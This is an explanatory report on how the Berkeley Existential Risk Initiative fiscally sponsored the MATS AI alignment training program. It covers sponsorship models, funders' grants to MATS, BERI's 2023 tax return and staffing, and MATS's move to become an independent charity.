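# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as fiscal sponsor of MATS and other AI safety training programs

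## What BERI and MATS are, and how fiscal sponsorship works

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that handles administration for researchers who study existential risks, the dangers that could end human civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. BERI was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS, a program that trains researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), until MATS became a charity itself. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives donations and takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Foundations that wanted to fund MATS gave the money to BERI, which was responsible for how the program spent it.

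### BERI

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, founded BERI in 2017. In March 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects, gave BERI $14,838, all the money the fund then had, toward the $50,000 Critch had requested. The fund's record of the grant, *March 2017* (2017), explains that Critch set BERI up outside any university because an independent nonprofit could help several organizations and move faster than a university.

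In a proposal to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support." It asked for $403,890 to pay its core team and to hire staff for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that Open Philanthropy awarded that sum in July 2017. BERI also handled large gifts meant for others well before it took on MATS. According to the same timeline, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program in December 2017, and a month later the program awarded $800,000 to another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality.

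Sawyer Bernath took over BERI in 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In a post from early 2024, BERI said its collaborators included 37 university groups and that it had two full-time core staff, up from one the year before. It helps these groups with tasks that a university's own offices handle slowly or not at all, such as running a hiring round, paying a contractor abroad, or buying equipment.

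Some evidence suggests that BERI's help mattered. When BERI surveyed its collaborators in January 2022, respondents estimated that 35 percent of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 percent would have gone more slowly or taken more of their time. But only 28 of the 58 people approached replied, and BERI had favored people it had helped recently when choosing whom to survey. The survey covered university collaborations, so it doesn't show how well BERI served training programs.

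Elizabeth Cooper now runs BERI. Her profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where she was a visiting researcher from March 2024 to February 2025, lists her as BERI's deputy director at the time. In a 2026 EA Forum post, she reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million "in grants" in 2025, which could mean money received or paid out. BERI was then advertising for a deputy who could succeed her. In the advertisement, it described its work as "operational support and fiscal sponsorship" for university research groups "and other projects." The 2022 encyclopedia entry and the 2024 post describe only the university work, even though BERI was sponsoring MATS for part of that period.

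### MATS

MATS is a supervised research program for people who want to work on AI alignment. Each participant joins a cohort (one round of the program), works on a project under a mentor active in the field, and attends talks and workshops. The program began as SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars, where "ML" stands for machine learning and SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group of faculty and students at Stanford University. It later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, without SERI in the name, and is now run by the charity MATS Research Inc. MATS's *Financial Transparency* places BERI's sponsorship in the years "prior to 2024."

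### How sponsored money moves

A sponsorship normally starts with a written agreement. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 US sponsors and found that 92 percent of those that answered the question use a standard agreement with all their projects. Once the agreement is in place, donors give to the sponsor and name the project. Because the sponsor is a registered charity, an individual donor can deduct the gift from taxable income, and a foundation can treat it as an ordinary grant to a public charity.

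The sponsor records the gift as restricted funds, which it may spend only on the purpose the donor named, and is supposed to keep a separate balance for the project. However, 12 percent of the sponsors surveyed by Petkeviciute and colleagues said they do not track project money separately, and another 11 percent were unsure. The sponsor either pays the project's staff, stipends and suppliers from the project's balance or grants the money to the project, which pays them itself. The sponsor then reports the spending to the donor under the terms of the grant, and to the tax authority in its Form 990, the annual return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, best-paid staff and grants.

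The sponsor has to keep real control of the money throughout. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Fiscal Sponsorship* warns against a sponsor that acts as a "mere conduit," passing contributions to a person or company without the required oversight. The project's leaders may choose the mentors, curriculum and participants, but the sponsor must be able to refuse a payment.

Some sponsors also centralize accounting, human resources and other office work for their projects, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*, while others only receive the tax-deductible money and pass it along. On its Form 990, a sponsor that runs a project's payroll reports salaries and expenses, while one that passes the money along reports grants.

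### Model A and Model C

The attorney Gregory Colvin sorted fiscal sponsorships into lettered models in a 1993 book, and practitioners still use his letters. Two of the models dominate. In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project is a separate entity to which the sponsor passes on donations as grants. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the division of responsibilities and the usual charges:

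| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who owns the assets | The sponsor | The project, once it has received the grant |
| Who is liable for debts and claims | The sponsor | Generally the project; the sponsor must still ensure that the grant serves charitable purposes |
| Usual charge | 10–15% | 4–9% |

Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 for a summer research program that needs a coordinator, stipends for its participants and a rented office. Under Model A, a sponsor that charges 10 percent records a $100,000 contribution and moves $10,000 from the program's restricted fund to its own general fund. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* objects to calling this a fee, because the sponsor is charging one of its own accounts and gains no income. The remaining $90,000 might cover $45,000 for the coordinator, $35,000 in stipends and $10,000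 in rent. The sponsor hires the coordinator, files the payroll taxes, signs the lease and reports all of this spending as its own on its Form 990. If the program runs out of money before the last month's rent, the landlord can sue the sponsor. Any money left over belongs to the sponsor, which must still use it for the purpose the donor named.

Under Model C with a 5 percent charge, the sponsor keeps $5,000 and grants $95,000 to the program, which must be a separate entity, such as a corporation still waiting for its tax exemption. The program hires the coordinator, runs the payroll and signs the lease. It sends the sponsor expense reports, and a cautious sponsor may reimburse receipts instead of paying in advance. The sponsor's tax return shows a $95,000 grant and no salaries for the program, and an unpaid landlord has to pursue the program. The program has $5,000 more to spend than under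 Model A, but it must pay for its own bookkeeping, payroll service and insurance, so the lower charge may not leave it better off.

MATS says only that it was "fiscally sponsored," which fits either model. Salaries for the program in BERI's tax returns would suggest Model A, while grants to a separate MATS entity would suggest Model C.

### Why projects use sponsors, and what they give up

The most obvious advantage of fiscal sponsorship is speed. A new program can accept tax-deductible gifts as soon as it has an agreement with a sponsor, without first incorporating, recruiting a board and applying for exemption. The sponsor's reputation also helps with funders who have never heard of the program. Model A adds shared administration, and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors considers it particularly valuable for projects with employees. The sponsor runs payroll and benefits, buys insurance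 and files a single set of returns, and its corporate form protects the project's leaders from personal liability for many claims.

In return, a project pays its sponsor a share of its income. Social Good Fund takes 8 percent under Model A and 6.5 percent under domestic Model C, plus $29 a month. Tides, another large sponsor, charges 9 percent and says a well-run independent nonprofit spends 20 to 30 percent of its revenue on administration and overhead. Tides sells sponsorship, and its comparison makes the service look less expensive than it is, because a sponsored project still has its own office costs and managers.

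Projects give up some autonomy when they receive money through a sponsor. Under Model A, the sponsor's board has the final say and can change the program's direction, and even routine spending may have to wait for approval. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that 74 percent of the sponsors they surveyed do not include projects in governance.

The third drawback is that a Model A project has no legal existence apart from its sponsor, so the sponsor's troubles affect it directly. Northeastern University School of Law cautions that a sponsor's financial difficulties could harm the project's assets. Of the surveyed sponsors, 22 percent had less than a month's cash on hand, and another 26 percent had between one and three months'. The sponsor's other projects can also create risk. If one takes part in an election campaign, which US law forbids charities to do, it endangers the tax exemption that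 all the others depend on.

BERI had few staff compared with the sponsors in the survey. Sponsors with fewer than ten projects devoted an average of about three and a half full-time-equivalent staff to supporting them, summed across the functions that Petkeviciute and colleagues list. BERI had one full-time core employee before 2023 and two by the end of that year, and it also served dozens of university groups. This suggests that MATS's own staff, whoever formally employed them, did much of the program's day-to-day administration. The survey average includes much larger organizations, so the gap does not prove neglect.

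Of the departures reported in the survey, 49 percent were projects that became independent charities and 28 percent were projects that moved to another sponsor. MATS also became an independent charity.

### Did BERI charge MATS a fee?

No published source appears to say whether BERI charged MATS a fee. The EA Forum entry calls BERI's services "free," but that refers to its help for university research groups, and sponsoring a program that has its own employees is a larger commitment. BERI could have covered the cost itself, since donors had given it general support as well as money for particular collaborations, or it could have taken a percentage of MATS's funding, as most sponsors do.

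Open Philanthropy awarded BERI about $6.3 million for MATS. A 5 percent charge on that sum would be about $315,000, and a 15 percent charge about $945,000. If the sponsorship followed Model A, BERI's tax returns are unlikely to show what rate it charged, because the charge would be a transfer between two of BERI's own funds and would not appear as income. Only the agreement between BERI and MATS, or a budget attached to one of the grants, could show the rate.

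### Why another giver's name may appear

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, often recommends grants that another organization pays, and its wording reflects this. For example, it wrote that it had "recommended a grant of $70,000" to support BERI's university program for 2024. The money for such grants is often held in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. The donor has already given the money to the charity, which pays the grant and is listed as the giver in tax filings.

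MATS's list of donations since independence shows how this works. In 2025, the same circle of donors appears on it under three legal names. MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving "via National Philanthropic Trust" and $3,629,280 "via Silicon Valley Community Foundation," both charities that hold donor-advised funds. Two more payments, together worth about $4.6 million, came from Good Ventures Foundation, the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main funders.

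BERI's donor list follows a different convention. BERI's *Transparency* says the list may name the adviser of a donor-advised fund, or the person who controls a private foundation, instead of the legal donor. A grant for MATS could therefore appear under Open Philanthropy's name on its own website and in BERI's list, but under a community foundation's name in that foundation's Form 990. Anyone adding up the records has to match entries by recipient, amount and date to avoid counting the same money twice.

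## What the funders' records show

While BERI sponsored MATS, Open Philanthropy was the program's largest donor on record. Between November 2021 and November 2023, it awarded BERI $6,320,705 for MATS. From the third cohort on, it also funded the program through AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that paid the participants' stipends.

### Open Philanthropy's awards for MATS

| Date | Cohort | To BERI | To AI Safety Support |
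|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First | $195,000 | – |
| April 2022 | Second | $1,008,127 | – |
| November 2022 | Third | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| June 2023 | Fourth | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| November 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |
| May 2024 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 | – | $2,381,609 |
| **Total** | | **$6,320,705** | **$5,893,080** |

The first award was small because MATS was still a small program, which Open Philanthropy described as two months long, with students researching alignment problems under a mentor. The second award was five times as large as the first, and the third was twice as large as the second. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy awarded BERI only $428,942, and BERI and the other recipient together received less than half of what they had received for the third cohort.

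Money was short across the field by then. The Long-Term Future Fund explains in *April 2023* (2023) that it became more selective at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) write in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a lack of funding limited the size of the fourth cohort, which had 60 participants in its main research phase. MATS's executives had to ration places, and gave more to the mentors whose additional participants they thought would add the most.

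The largest award to BERI came just before MATS left. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) dates the award to November 2023, and MATS places BERI's sponsorship in the years before 2024. Open Philanthropy does not name the cohort this award supported, but its award to AI Safety Support that month was for the winter 2023–24 program. Participants in that program were due to start work in Berkeley on January 8, so BERI received money for a cohort that did most of its work after the sponsorship had ended. MATS's later accounts show that BERI passed $1.5 million to the new charity in 2024.

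### Why the money went to more than one organization

AI Safety Support paid stipends, and MATS paid for nearly everything else. MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that AI Safety Support would pay each participant $12,000 for completing the program, while MATS would provide housing, travel support and a shared office. The $732,631 that AI Safety Support received for that cohort would cover 61 stipends, about one per participant if the cohort was as large as the previous one. The match is approximate, because participants working with one of the mentors received another $4,800 for a training phase, but it suggests that AI Safety Support had little left for other costs.

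Because BERI was MATS's sponsor, it was responsible for the program's housing, travel and office bills and for its staff. It probably also paid the stipends for the first two cohorts. Open Philanthropy says its first award to AI Safety Support for MATS followed its April 2022 support, which went to BERI, and mentions no earlier role for AI Safety Support.

Open Philanthropy does not explain why it divided the money. Limits on what BERI could do were probably not the reason, because the division continued after MATS left BERI. In May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), AI Safety Support received two grants for the next two cohorts, and a month later MATS's new charity received a separate award for them. In 2025, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* still told applicants that "MATS itself cannot provide any funding" and that AI Safety Support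 would pay them $14,400.

The same page suggests a legal reason. MATS advised participants to regard their stipends as private grants from AI Safety Support, "not MATS," for independent research and attendance at a seminar. It also told applicants from abroad that they could come on B-1 visas, which are for business visitors and do not permit ordinary employment in the United States. A stipend from the organization that ran the program might have looked more like a wage. MATS does not give this as its reason, and its *Frequently asked questions* now offers a stipend of $1,600 a week from MATS itself.

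A third organization, the London AI company Conjecture, handled part of the program. Some participants continue their research for several months after the main phase, and in October 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded Conjecture $457,380 to provide them with an office and operations support in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes this as an extension for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records another $245,000 for the third cohort's extension. These two awards bring Open Philanthropy's support for MATS through November 2023 to about $10.5 million, of which BERI received 60 percent.

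### Other donors to MATS

The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applications and recommends which grants its donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, should make. According to the fund, its first $2 million or so came in 2019 from BERI's grants program, which Tallinn had funded.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has two entries for MATS in its list for the second half of 2023, both with BERI as the receiving charity. The entry for the main program contains three amounts:

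- $297,818 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate funding round that ran at the same time and also drew most of its money from Tallinn;
- $48,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own evaluation;
- $885,000 as a Speculation Grant, which the fund can award before an evaluation is complete.

According to the fund's notes, the Speculation Grant replaced the other two amounts, so MATS was due $885,000. Adding up the row would overstate the grant by $345,818.

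This money probably helped pay for the fourth cohort. Rocket and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and the Speculation Grantors, and write that MATS could not have run the summer 2023 program without them. Open Philanthropy's award to BERI for that cohort was about $7,100 per participant, which would not go far toward two months of housing, meals and office space in Berkeley, let alone staff. The Speculation Grant was more than twice as large.

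The other entry is $282,300 from Lightspeed Grants for "MATS London Ltd." The name refers to a British company, which would have been legally separate from BERI. If BERI passed the money to it as a grant, the London part of MATS fitted Model C, whatever the arrangement in Berkeley. The two entries total $1,167,300.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, lists a combined $881,000 in its 2023 tax return for two university collaborations and "MATS London". Tallinn may have given this money on the recommendation of Lightspeed Grants or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes sends grants through donor-advised funds other than its own.

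The amounts do not confirm that explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $631,000 for BERI's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $522,000 for the one with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Together these exceed $881,000, even without anything for London. Founders Pledge may have paid only part of them, or its filing may refer to different collaborations. In either case, adding the $881,000 to MATS's total would be a mistake, because most of it may have gone to the universities' projects and the rest may duplicate the Lightspeed grant.

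The other entry is $237,000 for MATS in Good Ventures Foundation's 2024 filing. It is probably a payment toward an award that Open Philanthropy had already announced, since Good Ventures pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. MATS's list of donations for 2024 has no gift from Good Ventures, so the money most likely went to BERI or AI Safety Support. Each had a recent award made up of two grants, and Open Philanthropy published only the combined amounts, $2,641,368 for BERI in November 2023 and $2,381,609 for AI Safety Support in May 2024, so the $237,000 could belong to either award. It is safer to leave the payment out of the $6.3 million total, which would be less than 4 percent too low if the payment was a separate grant to BERI.

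### Other training programs

BERI was already paying students on behalf of SERI, the Stanford group, before MATS existed. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $210,000 for stipends in SERI's summer research fellowship. BERI's staff reviewed the grant description before Open Philanthropy published it, so it is better evidence of what BERI did than most grant pages. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022) records a 2022 award of $400,000 for the program, which matched students with mentors who worked on existential risk, but it does not mention stipends or any other specific cost.

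BERI also received $333,000 for its collaboration with SERI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*. Because the grant was for general support, BERI could have spent it on the fellowship, which SERI ran itself, or on SERI's other work. SERI does not appear in the fund's 2026 list, which is weak evidence that BERI no longer raises money for it there.

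BERI supplied money and equipment for interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and the center supervised their research. Good Ventures records an award of $500,000 over two years for the interns' stipends, software and computing power. This arrangement was closer to BERI's ordinary work for university groups than to its role at MATS, because the center belonged to a university and so did not need a charity to give it legal status.

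In 2025 Open Philanthropy made two grants totaling $380,800 for the summer fellowship run by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), one to the university and one to BERI. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) includes a summary of the university's grant, which it lists as $244,728. If that is one of the two grants, BERI received $136,072. These figures don't show which costs BERI covered, but it may have made the payments that a university handles slowly, as it does for other research groups.

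BERI still handles money for XLab. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $329,000 for XLab from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, with BERI as the receiving charity for the full amount. BERI is also the listed recipient for five other projects, not counting support for BERI itself. One of them, the ILINA Program in Kenya, offers fellowships to African researchers who work on risks from AI. The fund recommended $369,000 for ILINA in 2025 and $121,000 in 2026, plus $459,000 that it marks separately.

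The largest sum for any of BERI's projects in the 2026 round, $1,395,000 plus a separately marked $206,000, is for the Oxford China Policy Lab. BERI has received money for the lab since at least 2023. The lab is primarily a research group, and the fund gives the purpose only as general support, so the amount is weak evidence of how much training BERI sponsors. BERI also clearly receives money for XLab and ILINA, which run fellowships, but the list does not show what share of it reaches the fellows.

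### What grant databases leave out

Open Philanthropy's award dates don't always match its payment dates. It dated its $3,382,029 award to MATS's new charity to June 2024, but MATS received $3,000,000 that month and the remaining $382,029 in November. BERI's awards may also have arrived in installments. Part of the November 2023 award could have reached BERI in 2024, which would put that part in a different year's tax return.

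Award dates can conflict between records. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2022 SERI fellowships dates the previous year's $210,000 grant to March 2021, while Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021) gives May. Open Philanthropy's page on the first MATS cohort also refers to support in May 2021, apparently the same grant. One date may mark the decision and the other the payment, or one may be an error. The difference does not change annual totals here because both dates fall in 2021, but a two-month difference could move a November or December award into another year.

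Revisions make it hard to trace particular sums. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of its award for the second cohort in January 2023, nine months after making it, and gives only the new figure of $1,008,127. Without the original figure, a reader cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy increased the award, perhaps because the cohort cost more than expected, or reduced it, perhaps because BERI had not needed all the money. A budget or news report from 2022 might correctly give a different figure for the same award.

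Many of the awards combine several grants. The $195,000 for the first cohort consisted of three, and Open Philanthropy does not publish their separate amounts or purposes. One might have been for stipends and another for an office, or BERI might have asked for more money as the cohort grew. Combining grants also makes it hard to match an award with a payment in a tax return, as with the $237,000 from Good Ventures.

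A search for BERI would miss the $5.9 million that went to AI Safety Support and the $702,380 that went to Conjecture. A search by subject could also miss awards, because Open Philanthropy classed BERI's award for the fourth cohort as work on risks from advanced AI, but classed AI Safety Support's award for the same cohort as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. A reader could also count an award twice, since Good Ventures republishes many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022), for example, repeats the third cohort's $2,047,268. BERI's own donor list is not enough to determine which awards are missing, because BERI names only donors who have given permission and combines the rest into a single line for each year.

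Open Philanthropy's descriptions give little detail about what BERI did. Open Philanthropy never calls BERI a fiscal sponsor on its pages for the five MATS awards. It refers to BERI's "collaboration" with SERI for the first four cohorts and with AI Safety Support in November 2023. One award described this way, for $2,047,268, may have paid for salaries, rent, flights and meals, but Open Philanthropy gives no amount for any of them.

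## What BERI's tax returns show about hosting MATS

In 2023, BERI spent more on MATS than on all its other work combined, and it employed the program's two directors. Both facts come from BERI's 2023 Form 990, which Sawyer Bernath signed in November 2024. The form's revenue and spending totals match BERI's audited accounts for that year.

### BERI's spending in 2023

BERI reported three programs: MATS, its main university collaborations, and a trial program for a wider range of academic groups.

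| | Spending | Grants included |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,722,621 | $541,552 |
| University collaborations (main) | $2,262,810 | $295,750 |
| University collaborations (trial) | $220,664 | $10,010 |
| **All programs** | **$6,206,095** | **$847,312** |
| Management | $742,769 | – |
| Fundraising | $3,624 | – |
| **Total** | **$6,952,488** | **$847,312** |

BERI spent $3,722,621 on MATS, which was 60 percent of its program spending ($6,206,095) and 54 percent of all its spending ($6,952,488). Yet BERI still called collaborating with university groups its main strategy in the mission statement on the same return, and did not mention MATS there.

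The amount is close to what donors had provided. Open Philanthropy's awards to BERI for the third and fourth cohorts, plus the two sums for MATS in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 list, total $3,643,510, about 2 percent less than BERI spent. The figures are this close partly by luck, because cohorts don't follow calendar years and some of the money may have arrived late.

MATS cost more than $3.7 million to run that year. BERI's figure leaves out Conjecture's spending in London and the stipends that AI Safety Support paid with its own awards.

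### What the expense lines can show

BERI also reported its spending by type, but those figures combine all its projects. Travel cost $1,573,815, more than any other line on the return and nearly five times as much as in 2022. The IRS's travel line includes lodging and meals, so BERI may have recorded housing for MATS participants there, but some of the money could have paid for university researchers' trips. Occupancy, which is mostly rent, quadrupled to $434,406. MATS needed an office in Berkeley for dozens of people, but BERI did not report how much of the rent was for MATS.

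BERI spent $3,181,069 on MATS, excluding grants. Its payroll for all programs was $1,846,622, so even if all of it was for MATS, at least $1.3 million went to the program's other costs, such as housing, flights, office space and contractors.

BERI probably paid few of the participants' stipends. Its grants to individuals in the United States totaled $160,793 across all projects, enough for 13 stipends at the $12,000 offered for winter 2023–24. The summer cohort alone had 60 participants. BERI could have recorded stipends on another line, but the low figure is consistent with AI Safety Support's role in paying them.

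By the end of 2023, BERI had also paid $421,888 for goods and services it had not yet used. MATS's next cohort was due to start in Berkeley on January 8, so part of this may have been for the cohort's housing or office.

### MATS staff on BERI's payroll

Six BERI employees earned more than $100,000 in 2023. Two of them, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were titled co-director of the MATS program and worked 40 hours a week. Including benefits, Kidd received $155,465 and Smith $143,237. Bernath, BERI's executive director, received $141,933, the least of the six. The other three were a policy analyst and two machine learning engineers, none with a MATS title. These figures suggest that BERI based salaries on each project's budget and the market for the job, and did not keep project staff's pay below its own director's.

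BERI had 30 employees that year but only two full-time core staff by year's end, so most of the others probably worked for MATS or university groups. BERI did not report how many worked for each.

BERI employed the directors, which is strong evidence for Model A, in which the project is legally part of the sponsor. The spending fits too, since about 85 percent of what MATS spent went to costs that BERI paid itself and 15 percent went to grants. BERI named two US organizations that received grants in 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the University of California, Berkeley, and neither was a MATS entity. The filing MATS lists for its new charity that year is a Form 990-N, the short notice that the IRS accepts from organizations with very little income, so BERI evidently still handled the program's US finances.

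MATS in London may have worked differently. BERI's grants for MATS exceeded its grants to all recipients in the United States ($228,976) by $312,576, so at least that much must have gone abroad. Nearly all of BERI's foreign grants went to Europe, so some of this money may have gone to MATS London Ltd, the British company in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. That would fit Model C. However, BERI reported foreign recipients by region, not by name, and seven individual researchers in Europe received $191,200.

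The most likely arrangement is Model A in Berkeley, possibly combined with Model C in London. The agreement between BERI and MATS could still contain terms that a tax return would not show, such as who owned the program's name and how either side could end the sponsorship.

Model A would have made BERI's board responsible for MATS. The board's three voting members were Bernath, Andrew Critch and Charles Jess Riedel. Critch and Riedel each worked an average of one hour a week for BERI. They could have approved a budget or a major contract in that time, but they could hardly have reviewed a program's routine spending. Bernath and the MATS directors must have made most of the routine spending decisions.

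### How MATS changed BERI's finances

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,796,484 | $6,862,246 | $7,268,852 |
| Spending | $2,449,349 | $3,434,694 | $6,952,488 |
| Net assets at year-end | $2,372,706 | $5,800,258 | $6,116,622 |
| Open Philanthropy awards to BERI for MATS | $195,000 | $3,055,395 | $3,070,310 |

BERI's revenue rose by about $4.1 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's awards for MATS rose by about $2.9 million, which would account for 70 percent of that increase if BERI received each award in the year it was made. BERI's spending rose more slowly that year because the larger of the two 2022 awards came in November. BERI began 2023 with much of its 2022 income unspent, and its spending doubled that year while its revenue grew by only 6 percent.

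MATS's exact share of BERI's spending is harder to find for the earlier years, but in 2021 it must have been small. Open Philanthropy made its first award for MATS, of $195,000, that November. Even if BERI had spent it all by the end of December, it would have been 8 percent of the year's spending.

BERI's 2022 return, which Intellispect republishes, does not mention MATS in its program descriptions. MATS was probably part of the "collaborations program," since BERI listed Stanford University among its partners and Open Philanthropy described the awards as support for BERI's collaboration with SERI. As a rough estimate, if BERI spent all of the second cohort's $1,008,127 award in 2022, MATS accounted for 29 percent of that year's spending. Adding the first award brings the share to 35 percent. Some of the November award may also have gone toward preparing the third cohort, which would raise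 the share further.

On these estimates, MATS accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase in BERI's spending in 2023. BERI also expanded its university program that year, taking on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year.

The number of employees rose from 17 to 30. The 2022 return does not list Kidd or Smith among the best-paid employees, so they either earned less than $100,000 as employees or worked for MATS on some other basis. BERI may have paid some of the program's early staff as contractors. It spent $1,018,204 on miscellaneous outside services in 2022, more than the $948,456 it spent on salaries and benefits, but it did not report which projects used those services.

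The pay BERI reported for officers, directors and key employees rose from $123,345 in 2022 to $978,594 in 2023 because of a difference in reporting. The 2023 figure equals the combined pay of all six employees who earned more than $100,000, including Kidd and Smith, while the 2022 figure appears to cover only Bernath.

### How little BERI could spend freely

BERI held nearly $6 million in cash and savings at the end of 2023, but most of it was committed to particular projects. Restricted funds made up $5,419,467 of its $6,116,622 in net assets, or 89 percent.

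The remaining $697,155 would have paid for about five weeks of BERI's total spending, but not all of it may have been available to spend. BERI owned equipment worth $558,739, and if it counted all of that equipment as unrestricted, it had only about $138,000 in other unrestricted assets.

This mattered for MATS because a Model A sponsor is liable for a project's unpaid bills. BERI's unrestricted funds equaled about ten weeks of its spending on MATS, so it could not have financed a cohort for long while waiting for a grant. MATS needed donors to commit money before a cohort began, as Open Philanthropy did in November 2023.

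Excluding $389,745 in returned grant money, BERI's management costs were $353,024, or 5.7 percent of program spending. If BERI had divided that cost in proportion to spending, MATS's share would have been about $212,000. BERI could have covered its management costs by charging much less than the 10 to 15 percent that sponsors usually charge under Model A. This comparison is rough because BERI may have recorded some of the work of supporting MATS as a program cost.

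BERI also reported $279,826 in revenue from "program services" in 2023, and none in 2022. This was probably not a sponsorship fee charged to MATS, because such a fee would not count as revenue under Model A. The entry also rose to $673,250 in 2024, after MATS had become independent, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data.

### The returned grant funds

BERI listed $389,745 in its 2023 return as "return of grant funds," without naming the recipient or giving a reason. BERI recorded the payment under management, so it is not part of the $3.7 million in MATS spending. No published source connects it with MATS.

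A possible explanation is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded charities. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, lawyers for its estate tried to recover donations. BERI later announced that it had returned all its FTX money under a settlement. EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* dates the announcement to February 12, 2024.

The timing is plausible. BERI uses accrual accounting, which records a cost when the organization owes it, even if it pays later. A settlement that BERI reached in 2023 and paid in 2024 could appear in the 2023 return. BERI's unpaid bills and other accrued expenses also rose by $651,251 during 2023, more than enough to include the returned money. FTX's lawyers were approaching other charities around then. CarbonPlan (2024), a nonprofit that studies climate policy, received their request at the end of December 2023 and agreed to return its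 donation.

The amount fits less well, because the EA Forum entry on BERI lists only $100,000 from FTX's Future Fund as of July 2022, about a quarter of what BERI returned. If all the returned money came from FTX, BERI must have received more later in 2022 or from another part of FTX. Alternatively, BERI may have returned unspent money to an unrelated donor. It reported another $16,509 as a returned grant in 2024, so such payments may be a normal part of its work. FTX is still the best available explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

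### What BERI's collaborators thought of its help

The returns list BERI's spending but don't measure how well it served the people it supported. The best evidence of how well it served them is BERI's January 2022 survey, in which collaborators estimated that about a third of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it.

BERI also asked what share of projects it had made slower or more difficult. Of 23 respondents, 22 said none and one said 20 percent. The written comments were also favorable. Several respondents praised BERI's speed, and one doubted that they could have set up their organization without it. Among the few complaints, one respondent found BERI's advice generally good but sometimes wrong, and another lost access to BERI's help after leaving an organization and had to move their operations elsewhere.

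These results probably overstate how much difference BERI made. Respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI, and satisfied collaborators may have been more likely to reply. The averages also weight every respondent equally, as if each had worked with BERI on the same number of projects, which BERI acknowledges is untrue.

The survey is even weaker evidence about MATS, both because it covered university collaborations and because it came early in BERI's work with MATS. By January 2022, Open Philanthropy had made only the first of its awards for MATS, and BERI had not yet handled most of the hiring, housing and travel that later made MATS its largest program.

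## How MATS became an independent charity

MATS left BERI gradually. Its new charity, MATS Research Inc., existed by the end of 2023, but BERI still paid about $1.6 million of the program's costs in 2024. BERI also transferred $1.95 million to the charity between January 2024 and March 2025.

### When MATS Research began

MATS has a page listing its articles of incorporation, its application for tax exemption and the letter in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted it, but the page gives no dates for them. It also lists a tax notice for 2023, so the company must have existed by December 31 of that year. The IRS may not have approved the exemption when MATS filed the notice, because a new charity can file one while its application is pending.

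The IRS had probably recognized MATS Research as a charity by June 11, 2024, when Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid it $3,000,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. A community foundation would normally wait for that recognition, because US tax rules require extra oversight when a donor-advised fund pays an organization that isn't a recognized charity. The exact date matters little to donors, since the IRS usually backdates an exemption to the day of incorporation if the charity applies within 27 months.

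### Why MATS left

Neither MATS nor BERI appears to have published a reason for the separation. MATS says only when BERI sponsored it, and BERI's forum post about its 2024 goals does not mention MATS.

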